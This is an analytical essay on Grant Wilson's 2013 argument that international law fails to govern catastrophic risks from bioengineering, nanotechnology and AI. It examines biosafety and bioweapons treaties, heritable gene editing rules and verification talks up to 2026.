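# Grant Wilson on why existing international law fails to address global catastrophic risks

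## What Wilson argued and what he required of the law

International law has no legislature, so states make much of it through treaties, which bind only the states that have agreed to them. States must also follow customary international law, which consists of unwritten rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and resolutions that urge states to act but do not bind them. A dangerous new technology can therefore escape regulation even if many documents mention it, because the relevant treaty has a gap, the relevant state never joined it, or the documents are not binding.

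In 2013 Grant Wilson argued that international law failed to address global catastrophic risks from three emerging technologies: bioengineering, nanotechnology (materials and machines at the scale of billionths of a metre) and artificial intelligence. He wrote that any country was "more or less free to develop these potentially dangerous technologies". His article in the Virginia Environmental Law Journal, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, set out to establish the dangers, find the gaps in the law and sketch a treaty to fill them.

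Wilson was then a recent graduate of Lewis & Clark Law School and an associate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation led by Seth Baum. He came to the subject from climate law. In a *Meet The Team Tuesdays* interview with Baum, he recalled representing small island states at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún and watching the negotiations stall. GCRI announced the article as its first research paper, linked to a preprint and told readers that the text still needed fact-checking.

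### The risks and the three premises

Wilson took his definitions from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The damage must reach several parts of the Earth, but not necessarily all of it. An event that killed 10,000 people would not count, while one that killed 10 million would. In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, Baum and Wilson (2013) place the threshold between these two figures and also cite a far stricter definition, the death of more than a quarter of humanity.

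An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or severe and permanent harm to humanity's future. Wilson counts the 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars as global catastrophes, but they were not existential because humanity recovered from them.

These definitions depend on how bad the event would be and set no minimum probability. Wilson thought the chances of disaster were low for all three technologies, but he wrote that AI would pose a risk of this kind even if the chance were enormously small. His first premise is therefore easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy, since almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause mass death.

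The case for a treaty rests on three premises:

1. Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI pose global catastrophic and existential risks.
2. Existing international rules either leave these technologies out or do too little about the risks.
3. A treaty based on the precautionary principle could reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Wilson wanted a more demanding version than the one in the UN climate convention, which says only that states should not use uncertainty as a reason for delay. A state can comply with that and still do nothing. He preferred the model of the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires parties to act in the best interest of the species when they are uncertain. A similar rule for laboratories would oblige states to take precautions before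 anyone had proved the danger.

Wilson's evidence for the first premise is strongest for bioengineering. In 2011, a Dutch laboratory and another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about 60 percent of people with reported infections, though Wilson noted that this overstates the true death rate because many infections go unreported. It had killed only 346 people because it spreads poorly from person to person, but the experiments suggested that scientists could remove this limit. Wilson thought the gravest dangers from the other two technologies, nanotechnology and AI, lay in the future. Existing nanomaterials might turn out to be toxic on a global scale, but he did not think they could end humanity; his worse scenarios involved self-replicating machines and new weapons. He judged the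 AI of his day to be nowhere near dangerous enough to pose a global catastrophic risk.

One weakness of the third premise is that Wilson did not say what level of risk is "acceptable". He left that to a future body of experts, with advice from the public. So when he calls an existing treaty insufficient, he is measuring it against a level that nobody had set. This matters little if the treaty requires nothing of a laboratory, but it matters more if the dispute is over whether the treaty's requirements are enough.

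### Why only bioengineering

Wilson analysed treaties in detail only for bioengineering. He said it was the only one of the three technologies that posed an immediate global catastrophic risk, and the only one with much law to analyse, since nanotechnology and AI were "essentially unregulated". Wilson (2012) restated the second reason in *Emerging Technologies*, a popular summary, saying that bioengineering was a good case study because several treaties touched on it but none dealt with it well.

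The second premise therefore has uneven support. Wilson reads the legal texts on bioengineering article by article, but for nanotechnology and AI he makes an assertion that may have been right in 2013 but that he does not demonstrate. He also goes beyond present dangers by reviewing the rules on heritable changes to human genes, a risk he assigns to the future. His review includes some soft law but hardly any customary law, which the preprint mentions in a footnote on how to interpret treaties.

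### The standard he applied

Wilson lists the provisions of his own proposed treaty, which would make precaution compulsory, give regulatory power to a panel of experts, set up special courts for disputes over these risks, let the public take part and see the relevant information, regulate scientists, secure laboratories and screen sensitive research before publication. He does not set out in one place the test by which he finds the existing treaties inadequate, but each of his objections to them implies a requirement.

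Wilson argued that the law must regulate hazardous activities themselves, and complained that the main biosafety treaty is about trade across borders, while a deadly virus usually sits in a laboratory inside one country. He also wanted rules that prescribe specific measures. In his view the biodiversity treaty fell short because it tells states to control the risks of modified organisms without mentioning laboratory standards, staff training or monitoring. The rules had to be binding too, and he dismissed calls for better laboratory safety by the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention as "nonbinding and thus ineffective". Finally, he required enforcement, and found no adequate means of enforcing the rules in any of the three treaties.

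The rules must include every state, and the United States, with some of the most sophisticated bioengineering in the world, had joined neither the biodiversity treaty nor the biosafety treaty. (Wilson mistakenly wrote in the popular summary that it had not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention either; it did so in 1975.) Last, the rules must work before the harm occurs, whereas a duty to warn neighbouring states about an escaped virus applies only after the escape.

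All of these requirements follow from one factual claim. Wilson argued that a single release of a dangerous organism in any state could cause catastrophic harm in most or all of the others. If one state let a contagious and lethal virus escape, perfectly run laboratories in every other state would not protect those states.

Several requirements follow. Every state must join the treaty, because a single state outside it can undo it. The treaty must set the level of safety, because a state that chooses its own level also chooses for everyone else, and its terms must be specific enough for a state to tell whether it has complied. The rules must be binding and enforced, because one government that ignores advice or breaks a rule without penalty is enough to cause disaster. They must cover purely domestic work as well as what crosses the border, because a release may come from either. And they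 must prevent harm rather than rely on damages, because no payment can make up for the death of millions.

The derivation proves a little less than Wilson wanted, because it supports a common minimum rather than identical rules everywhere. It also fits a contagious virus much better than toxic nanomaterials or heritable changes to human genes, where no single release spreads the harm around the world. The larger problem is that Wilson's standard tests whether the law is enough, and a treaty can fail several of these tests and still do a lot of good. If each laboratory has only a small chance of an accident, the total risk is roughly the sum of those chances, so every laboratory that improves lowers the total, even if others do not.

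### Competition and cost

Wilson argues that states would not regulate their own laboratories well, because regulation by only some states drives the work elsewhere and penalises whoever regulates first. His example is Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first person to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned the procedure. The anecdote also appears in the popular summary and in the paper with Baum. It is thin evidence, because it shows only a threat to move and because cloning one person would not have been a global catastrophe. Still, it illustrates the mechanism, which is plausible for research that needs little equipment.

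Wilson adds that states may race one another. He relies on the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which had warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. Some states may also fear that regulating their own industries would put them at a disadvantage against unregulated rivals. If cautious states ban a technology outright, he warns, "rogue states" may end up with a monopoly on it. Wilson also concludes from the dispute over the safety of a particle collider that scientists have private reasons to play down danger, including money, careers and rivalry with other groups.

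This makes a universal treaty both more necessary and harder to get. Baum's main criticism of the article was that it did not explain how to make states comply when they had great incentive to ignore the treaty and develop the technology anyway. Wilson conceded that this was very difficult, but replied that specific obligations work better than broad ones, and that strong deterrents and effective dispute settlement give states a reason to comply, as in the World Trade Organization. That is a fair answer for states that have already joined, but he could point only to public pressure, and perhaps the looming danger of a catastrophe, as ways to get states to join.

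Wilson and Baum (2013) describe a further obstacle, "treaty fatigue", in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. Some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, and some rich ones dislike international law or do not want to spend more on it. Wilson and Baum thought that relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe might create the political will. Wilson thus attributes states' reluctance to competition and cost, not to politicians looking no further than the next election.

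### Lerner's objection

Craig Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, attacks the idea that global threats need global institutions. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, does not mention Wilson, but his argument bears on Wilson's third premise. He doubts that such institutions are feasible, because states with much to gain from AI or nanotechnology will not surrender control of these technologies. He also doubts that they are desirable. He argues that a single body tends towards groupthink, while separate countries try different things and learn from the results. National governments also answer to voters and can act decisively, he says, citing the American project to build the atomic bomb and NASA's search for dangerous asteroids. He adds that a global authority strong enough to enforce its rules might itself threaten liberty.

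Lerner supports the case for separate efforts with arithmetic. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent.

The calculation is correct, and it suits the search for a vaccine or a way to deflect an asteroid, where one success is enough. Wilson is concerned with risks where one failure is enough, so every additional independent operator adds to the danger. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance of at least one release is the same 65 percent. The appeal to accountability has a similar flaw, since a government is accountable to its own voters but not to the foreigners its laboratories endanger. Lerner grants that states that fail to regulate science are "imposing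 risks on other nations", and that this is the standard argument for common rules.

Lerner's doubts about feasibility are harder to answer. He points out that individuals or small groups can do some of the dangerous research cheaply and out of sight, so a treaty would need investigators with wide powers. Baum and Wilson came close to agreeing when they wrote that only the most intrusive surveillance might be able to follow every researcher's decisions, and that such surveillance could itself lead to a global catastrophe. Still, existing law may have every gap that Wilson found, even if no treaty could close them all. For AI, Lerner himself suggests voluntary guidelines, like those that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975 for work on recombinant DNA. Such guidelines are soft law, which he describes earlier in the same article as easy to evade or ignore.

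## Accidental releases and the biosafety treaties

Biosafety, the prevention of accidental releases of dangerous organisms, is the easiest part of Wilson's argument to check because it concerns existing treaties whose wording is public. Suppose a laboratory engineers a contagious and lethal virus for a peaceful purpose, such as vaccine research, and the virus escapes. What did the law require of the state before the escape, and what does it require now?

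### The H5N1 controversy

Wilson had in mind a recent dispute over the H5N1 bird flu virus. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch work on the virus, announced his results, and scientists split over whether anyone should have done the experiments. Defenders argued that the virus might evolve to spread between mammals in nature anyway, and that it was better to study the change in advance. Critics feared that the virus might escape or be stolen. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* not to publish the findings in full. The journals complied, although the board could not compel them, and later published the papers with its support.

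That quarrel was mostly about deliberate misuse. The risk of an accident depends on the quality of the containment. Wilson reports that American and European guidelines recommended the highest of the four containment levels for such work, but that neither laboratory met this standard and the guidelines were not binding. He also lists earlier escapes: a fatal smallpox infection in 1978, SARS infections from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and a British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007 that probably came from a leaking pipe. He blames a Chinese laboratory for the swine flu of the late 2000s as well, but he seems to have confused two outbreaks, since the flu strain suspected of escaping from a laboratory is one that reappeared in 1977.

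The list shows that laboratories leak, but it doesn't give the probability that a leak will become a catastrophe. Wilson quotes the chemist Richard Ebright, who predicted that the altered H5N1 would "inevitably escape, and within a decade", but fifteen years later no escape is known.

### The Convention on Biological Diversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every state has joined, mainly covers conserving species and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Article 8(g) also requires parties to have means to "regulate, manage or control the risks" from the use and release of living modified organisms. The duty covers organisms likely to harm the environment in ways that could affect biodiversity, "taking also into account the risks to human health".

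Wilson argues that the term "living modified organism" in the Convention on Biological Diversity covers an engineered virus. The Convention does not define the term, so he borrows the definition in the Cartagena Protocol, a later agreement under that treaty. The Protocol defines it as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, and expressly counts viruses as living organisms.

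Wilson then has to show that the clause covers laboratory work. He concedes that work in a sealed laboratory is not a "release", since the seal is meant to keep the organism in. But the Protocol also defines "contained use" as operations inside a facility whose safeguards limit the organism's contact with the outside world, and the Convention's unqualified word "use" must be at least as broad. A government that left its private laboratories unregulated could therefore be in breach.

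This reading is sound, although one argument for it is weak. Wilson justifies borrowing the definition by citing a rule about instruments made in connection with the conclusion of a treaty, but states adopted the Protocol eight years after the Convention. The ordinary meaning of the words would have led him to the same reading.

He does not mention two limits that help his case. One is that the clause protects biodiversity first and people second. Baum and Wilson imagine a pandemic that kills every human and leaves other species intact, and it is doubtful that such a virus would have the "adverse environmental impacts" that Article 8(g) requires. H5N1 is an easier case because it also kills birds. The Protocol has nearly the same phrase about human health, and IUCN, an international union of governments and conservation groups, writes in its *Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on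 Biosafety* that it is controversial whether the phrase covers direct harm to people.

Article 8(g) is also limited to "modified" organisms, so it doesn't cover natural viruses in laboratory freezers, however dangerous they are. The viruses that cause smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease are all natural, so the article would not have applied to any of the escapes on Wilson's list.

Wilson's main objection is that the clause prescribes no specific measures, and he is right. Under Article 8, even the general duty applies only "as far as possible and as appropriate". His second objection, that the Convention has no enforcement mechanism, is slightly overstated. Article 27 lets a state take another to conciliation even if neither has accepted arbitration or the jurisdiction of a court. But the conciliators can only propose a solution, which the two states must consider in good faith, so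 they cannot force an unwilling government to inspect its laboratories.

### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is much more detailed, but mostly about shipments. For example, before a company first sends modified seeds abroad for planting, the importing state must receive notice and may refuse the seeds after a risk assessment.

Wilson bases his complaint that the Protocol is about trade on Article 4, which he quotes as applying the Protocol to the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms. He argues that "transboundary" modifies every item on the list, and that the Protocol therefore excludes purely domestic development and handling.

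The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) contains no such sentence. Article 4 covers the "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use" of organisms that may harm biodiversity. Wilson's list comes from Article 2(2), which does not use the word "transboundary". It requires parties to ensure that all six activities take place "in a manner that prevents or reduces the risks" to biodiversity, again taking human health into account.

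The mistake matters because his argument depends on the article's grammar. The real Article 4 uses "transboundary movement", which is defined as the movement of an organism from one party to another, so "transboundary" cannot easily be read as also describing "handling and use". IUCN likewise treats cross-border movement as only one of several activities the article covers, and explains the awkward drafting as a compromise. Developing countries, many of which had no biosafety laws, wanted a treaty on every use of modified organisms, while most developed countries wanted one on cross-border movement alone.

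Although Wilson was wrong to put domestic laboratory work outside the Protocol, he was right that the Protocol does little to address its risks. IUCN describes the purpose of Article 2 as emphasising general rules rather than creating new obligations "as such", though a few paragraphs later it calls Article 2(2) a requirement. A state could also argue that it had "reduced" the risk by making its laboratories very slightly safer.

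Article 16(3) is a bigger problem for Wilson's reading, because it requires every party to take "appropriate measures to prevent unintentional transboundary movements" of modified organisms. IUCN lists accidental release from a contained facility as one way such a movement can start. For example, a technician infected with a modified virus at work could carry it abroad by plane. Wilson quotes the clause, yet he also writes that the provisions on risk management apply only to imports and exports. He correctly objects that Article 17, on accidental releases, requires no preventive measures, but Article 16(3) already does.

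The clause lacks content, and IUCN acknowledges that the Protocol gives no specific guidance on how to choose measures for managing risk. The measures IUCN lists are buffer zones around fields, border rows of ordinary plants to catch pollen, and the removal of stray plants after the harvest, none of which would help a flu laboratory.

**Acceptable risk.** Wilson's best objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Protocol, assessors estimate overall risk from the likelihood and severity of harm, then recommend whether that risk is "acceptable or manageable". Expert guidance from 2011 left the final decision to each government, according to its own goals. Wilson points to modified crops, which the United States, Canada and Argentina grew widely while Europe and Japan resisted them. Such differences may be harmless for maize, but his standard requires at least a common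 minimum for a virus that could reach every country, and the Protocol does not set one.

A European Union directive described by IUCN requires anyone working with modified micro-organisms to assess the risk, assign the work to one of four classes with matching containment, and notify the authorities beforehand. These rules are specific and binding, and they cover purely domestic work. Wilson's discussion of the biosafety treaties does not mention them, although one of the two H5N1 laboratories he discusses was in the Netherlands. The directive shows that states can agree on laboratory rules, at least when they are neighbours with a common legislature and court.

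When a party knows of a release that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm, Article 17 requires it to notify the states that may be affected. In his popular essay, Wilson mocks this duty by imagining a Canadian prime minister phoning the American president to suggest he call in sick. He doesn't mention that the article also requires the party to share what it knows about the organism and immediately consult the other states so that they can take emergency measures. Getting this information early could speed up tests and vaccines and perhaps keep an outbreak small. But the duty begins only when the government knows of the escape, and by then an infected worker may have been travelling for a week.

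Wilson found no "meaningful recourse" against a party that breaks the rules. Article 34 required the parties to set up procedures for dealing with non-compliance, and in 2004 they created a fifteen-member Compliance Committee. A state that suffers from another party's failure to comply can bring the matter to the committee, which can give advice and help draw up a plan to correct the problem. The full meeting of the parties can issue a caution or publicise the breach, but the procedure includes no fines or trade sanctions. Wilson's objection holds if "meaningful" recourse means a penalty, but he should have mentioned the committee.

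The United States has still not joined the Convention or the Protocol. Of the two laboratories that caused the 2011 controversy, therefore, only the Dutch one was in a country bound by the treaties. American laboratories must follow domestic rules, but other states have no treaty right to insist on them. The rules also had gaps. Wilson cites a 2007 finding by Congress's audit office that no single federal agency was responsible for tracking high-containment laboratories and assessing their risks.

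### Liability and the arithmetic of rare disasters

In 2010 the parties to the Protocol added an agreement on liability, the *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). Whoever controls a modified organism that causes damage must report the damage, evaluate it and take "response measures" (containing the harm or restoring what was lost). If the operator fails to act, the authorities may take the measures themselves and recover the cost.

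Wilson objected that redress comes too late for a global catastrophe. He found one forward-looking clause, which he said requires an operator to act if there is a "significant likelihood" of damage. He reasoned that catastrophes would never trigger it because they are improbable.

Wilson cites the wrong clause and gets the adjective wrong. Article 5(5), which he cites, is about recovering costs. The trigger is in Article 5(3), which requires a "sufficient likelihood" of damage. The wording matters because a lawyer could argue that even a tiny chance is sufficient when millions of lives are at stake. Still, the clause concerns damage that will follow "if timely response measures are not taken", which fits an organism that is already escaping much better than a laboratory operating normally.

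Wilson does not raise a more basic obstacle, which is that the agreement applies only to damage from organisms "which find their origin in a transboundary movement". If a laboratory makes a virus and keeps it in the same country, the agreement requires nothing of the laboratory until the virus crosses a border.

Tests based on likelihood tend to miss this sort of risk. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10 million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which no government would accept from a factory. Yet the chance of such an accident over 20 years is only about 0.2 percent, so an inspector could truthfully report that one is very unlikely.

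Suppose fifty such laboratories operate for 20 years and their accidents are independent. The chance of no disaster in those 1,000 laboratory-years is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 9.5 percent, even though each laboratory is unlikely to cause one. The Cartagena Protocol's annex on risk assessment calls for a "case-by-case" approach and includes no step for combining the risks of separate cases.

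Wilson is a little too quick, though, to dismiss liability as working only after the event. An operator who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but that reason is weakest for the largest disasters. If the owner of the invented laboratory has assets of $100 million, its expected loss is at most $10,000 a year, because it cannot pay more than it has. That gives it little reason to spend money on preventing an expected 1,000 deaths. The Supplementary Protocol weakens the incentive further by letting states cap the costs they recover, grant whatever exemptions they see fit, and decide whether to require insurance. It also defines damage as harm to biodiversity and leaves compensation for injury and death to each state's civil law.

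### The law since Wilson wrote

When Wilson checked in April 2012, only the Czech Republic and Latvia had joined the Supplementary Protocol, which needed forty ratifications to enter into force. It entered into force on 5 March 2018 and has 55 parties, most recently Malta in June 2025, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Cartagena Protocol's information exchange. The Cartagena Protocol has more than 170 parties, so most of the states that accepted its rules on modified organisms have not joined the Supplementary Protocol, which covers paying for the damage.

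The parties to the biodiversity convention have moved slowly on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. In 2012 some countries sought a moratorium on its commercial use and its release into the environment, but Wilson notes that the final text only "urges" a precautionary approach. At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties agreed to prepare an action plan on training, technology transfer and knowledge sharing, and set up another expert group to study benefits and risks. These steps may help poorer countries regulate the field, but they set no standards for laboratories.

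Wilson's survey of treaties has no section on health law, which is a real omission because health law addresses human epidemics directly rather than through biodiversity. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of determining that an event may be an international emergency, and to share what it knows whatever the source of the outbreak. They cover an escaped virus whether it is engineered or natural, which closes one of the gaps in the biodiversity treaties.

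Most of these duties, however, concern detection, reporting and response. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added prevention to the capacities that states must develop, but they prescribe no containment standards. The WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, now in its fourth edition (2020), gives detailed advice on risk assessment, containment and staff training. It contains much of what Wilson found missing from the Convention, but states do not have to follow it. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states meet, passed another non-binding measure, a resolution urging governments to strengthen their control of biological risks in laboratories.

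The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, comes closer to a binding duty of prevention. Under it, parties' national plans for preventing pandemics should cover the management of biological risks in laboratories. But each party is to do this according to its own capacities and circumstances, and the agreement gives the WHO no authority to dictate national laws, so each country still chooses its own level of safety, as it does under the Cartagena Protocol. The agreement is also not in force. States can sign it only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogen samples, and it then needs sixty ratifications. The United States is unlikely to ratify it, since in 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the WHO and rejected the amendments to the Health Regulations.

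## Biological weapons and the alteration of human genes

The biosafety treaties concern organisms that escape by accident, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, covers those that somebody steals or spreads on purpose. The United States is a party to the BWC, although Wilson wrote otherwise in his popular essay. Its absence is the largest gap in the membership of the biodiversity treaties.

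### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents for hostile ends. It does not list forbidden agents, so whether a party may hold anthrax depends on the quantity and the purpose. A laboratory may keep a few vials to test a vaccine, but a government would find it hard to justify growing anthrax by the tonne for peaceful use.

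Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers viruses that nobody had imagined in 1972. It also covers natural organisms, which the rules on "modified" organisms leave out. But Wilson concludes that legitimate research usually falls outside Article I, even if the virus might escape or the published results might help a terrorist. For example, the scientists who altered H5N1 had a peaceful purpose, however risky the experiment, because they wanted to learn how a pandemic might start.

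Wilson is right, although the word "justification" leaves a little room for argument. A lawyer might argue that an experiment has no justification if its danger far exceeds its value. The more natural reading is that a peaceful purpose must explain the type and amount of the agent, whether or not that purpose is worth the risk. The parties have generally read the article this way.

### Transfers and the duty to share

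Article III forbids parties to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", or to help any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Wilson suggests that this might apply if a state let scientists publish research that gave malevolent people a usable technique. That reading is a stretch, because the ban on transfers covers private recipients but concerns only agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, not published methods. The ban on assistance could cover information, but it mentions only help to states and international organisations.

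Wilson then argues that Article X exempts peaceful exchange. The article goes further and makes exchange a duty, since parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The two articles do not conflict on paper, but the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the exporting government has to guess how it will be used.

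The parties have never agreed on how cautious that guess should be. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites two positions from earlier review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years. One is that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. The other is that they should have "effective national export controls" and authorise a transfer only if the intended use is permissible. In 2012, the Dutch government used export controls to make Ron Fouchier obtain a licence before he sent his H5N1 paper to *Science*.

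Neither position addresses accidents. Article III does not prohibit a company from shipping a dangerous virus to a badly run laboratory if the laboratory intends to use it peacefully.

### The provisions Wilson left out

The preprint relies on Articles I, III and X, and omits three rules that bear on its conclusion.

Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities banned by Article I, anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government must therefore stop private citizens from making biological weapons, as well as refrain from making them itself. When the parties reviewed Article IV in 2006, they called for measures to "ensure the safety and security" of agents in laboratories and in transit. Their 2011 review made an even weaker call, for "voluntary management standards". Wilson is right to complain that these biosafety calls are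 not binding, but Article IV itself is. A state that let anyone take smallpox from a laboratory could hardly claim to have taken the necessary measures.

That argument applies only to theft. A technician who catches a virus at work has not acquired a weapon, so Article IV gives biosecurity a binding basis but does almost nothing for biosafety.

Article VI lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Wilson should have included this route in his account of enforcement, although it has a poor record. The Soviet Union, a party from the beginning, ran a vast secret weapons programme, and Baum and Wilson mention its efforts to engineer antibiotic-resistant anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad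 meat, and no state lodged a complaint. A complaint would probably have failed because the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

The first formal complaint came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia proposed a commission of inquiry. Two members of the Council voted for it, three voted against and ten abstained.

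Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the most serious omission. The Council passed it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member, whatever treaties that member has joined. The resolution requires all states to outlaw making, acquiring or using biological weapons by "non-State actors", meaning people and groups who act without a state's lawful authority. States must also control exports, protect facilities and take "appropriate effective measures" to account for and secure materials that could be used in such weapons.

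Wilson objected that only 165 states had joined the BWC, so dangerous work could take place in the others. Resolution 1540 addresses much of this objection because it requires those states, too, to keep pathogens from terrorists. But a government outside the convention can still build a biological arsenal without breaching the resolution, and each state decides which measures are "appropriate". The committee that oversees the resolution studies national reports and has no inspectors. Germs are also harder to account for than uranium, since a thief can take a drop of a culture and grow more while the inventory still looks complete.

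The number of parties to the convention matters less now that more states have joined. CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service, counted 165 parties in 2011, 177 in 2016 and 184 in 2022. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gives the current figure as 189.

### Verification

Wilson objects that no body checks whether states comply, and none of these rules solves that problem. The parties exchange annual reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports and many states do not submit any.

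In the 1990s the parties tried to negotiate a protocol with compulsory declarations and inspections. In a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), each state would have had sixty days after the protocol took effect to send an initial declaration to a new organisation. Square brackets marked the words still in dispute, including the deadline, the organisation and even the word "verification".

The talks collapsed in 2001, when the George W. Bush administration withdrew. According to Wilson, it said the protocol would not work, would harm research on defences against biological weapons and would impose costs on the biotechnology industry. The Obama administration also opposed the protocol, arguing that cheats could easily keep up a false appearance of legitimacy and that the technology was becoming harder to monitor.

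The American objection follows from the design of Article I, which makes legality depend on purpose. Inspectors can count vials and measure fermenters, but they cannot see what the owner intends to do with them. Inspection can still be useful without proving intent. A declared vaccine plant that makes no vaccine needs explaining, and a government that expects inspectors has to spend more on concealment.

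The loss of the protocol matters less for Wilson's purposes than he implies, because the protocol would have enforced a treaty that permits the research he feared most. Inspectors would have checked whether work was peaceful, and the H5N1 experiments would have passed. Declarations might still have shown other governments where the riskiest laboratories were.

After two decades of deadlock, the 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through "possible legally-binding measures" on verification. The group works by consensus, so any party can block the result. Its October 2025 draft proposed a second group, open to all parties, rather than a verification system. The second group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference due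 in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

The draft was even weaker on laboratory safety. It recommended that states "should be encouraged" to encourage laboratories to uphold the highest possible standards. It also proposed raising the full-time staff of the convention's support unit from four to seven.

Guthrie (2025) reported that the group had failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 and would have to reconvene in 2026. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August 2026 the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The Dutch diplomat handling verification offered a compromise. According to a UN transcript, the future talks would cover the Article I categories of banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

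By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, including nearly all the wording on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because no state has to stand by its agreement to any part until the group adopts the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, lists transfer controls among the issues still deeply in dispute. The old disagreement over Articles III and X could therefore prevent an agreement on verification.

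UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates on the opening day that the convention still has no way to verify compliance. Wilson's objection still applies, and even a successful session would only start new talks about it.

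### Heritable changes as a catastrophic risk

Wilson's third danger from bioengineering is altering human genes in ways that children inherit. He takes most of his scenario from a 2002 article by the health lawyer George Annas and colleagues. Genetically enhanced people might become a separate species or subspecies and regard ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages", whom they could enslave or kill. Ordinary humans might foresee this and attack first. Wilson also reports the fear that people would lose whatever makes them human, but that is a moral objection and would not by itself be a catastrophe under his definition.

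Wilson acknowledges that advocates of altering human genes hope for longer lives, greater intelligence and an end to inherited defects, and that altered and unaltered people might live together peacefully. But he argues that the possibility of a good outcome does not justify disregarding the risk of catastrophe.

That reply proves very little, because it would apply to almost anything. For the scenario to come true, scientists would have to produce large and reliable enhancements, many parents would have to use them, the enhanced would have to form a distinct group, and one group would then have to enslave or mass murder the other. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, so even the first step is a long way off. Each generation takes decades to grow up, so governments would have time to respond, which they would not have with an escaped virus. International law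 also already forbids slavery and mass murder.

Wilson himself seems to have given this risk less weight elsewhere. Baum and Wilson name only two general risks from bioengineering, accidents and weapons.

### The Oviedo Convention and the softer rules

Wilson finds only one binding treaty on heritable genetic changes, the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, signed in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. Article 13 permits intervention in the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids it if the "aim" is to make a change that descendants would inherit.

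Wilson reads this as a strict ban on all inheritable alterations, but the word "aim" makes it slightly narrower. The treaty's explanatory report allows treatments such as chemotherapy, which may damage a patient's eggs or sperm as an unwanted side effect. His reading is correct for deliberate changes, and the report mentions the danger to the human species that worries him.

By Wilson's own standard this is a good rule, because it is specific and binding, covers work inside a single country, applies before any child is born, and is backed by sanctions that the treaty requires parties to provide. But too few states have joined. Wilson counted 29 of the Council's 47 member states as "signatories", though 29 was the number that had ratified. The number of parties has hardly changed since then, and the Council now has 46 members, having expelled Russia. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia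 were also eligible to join because they helped draft the treaty, but none did.

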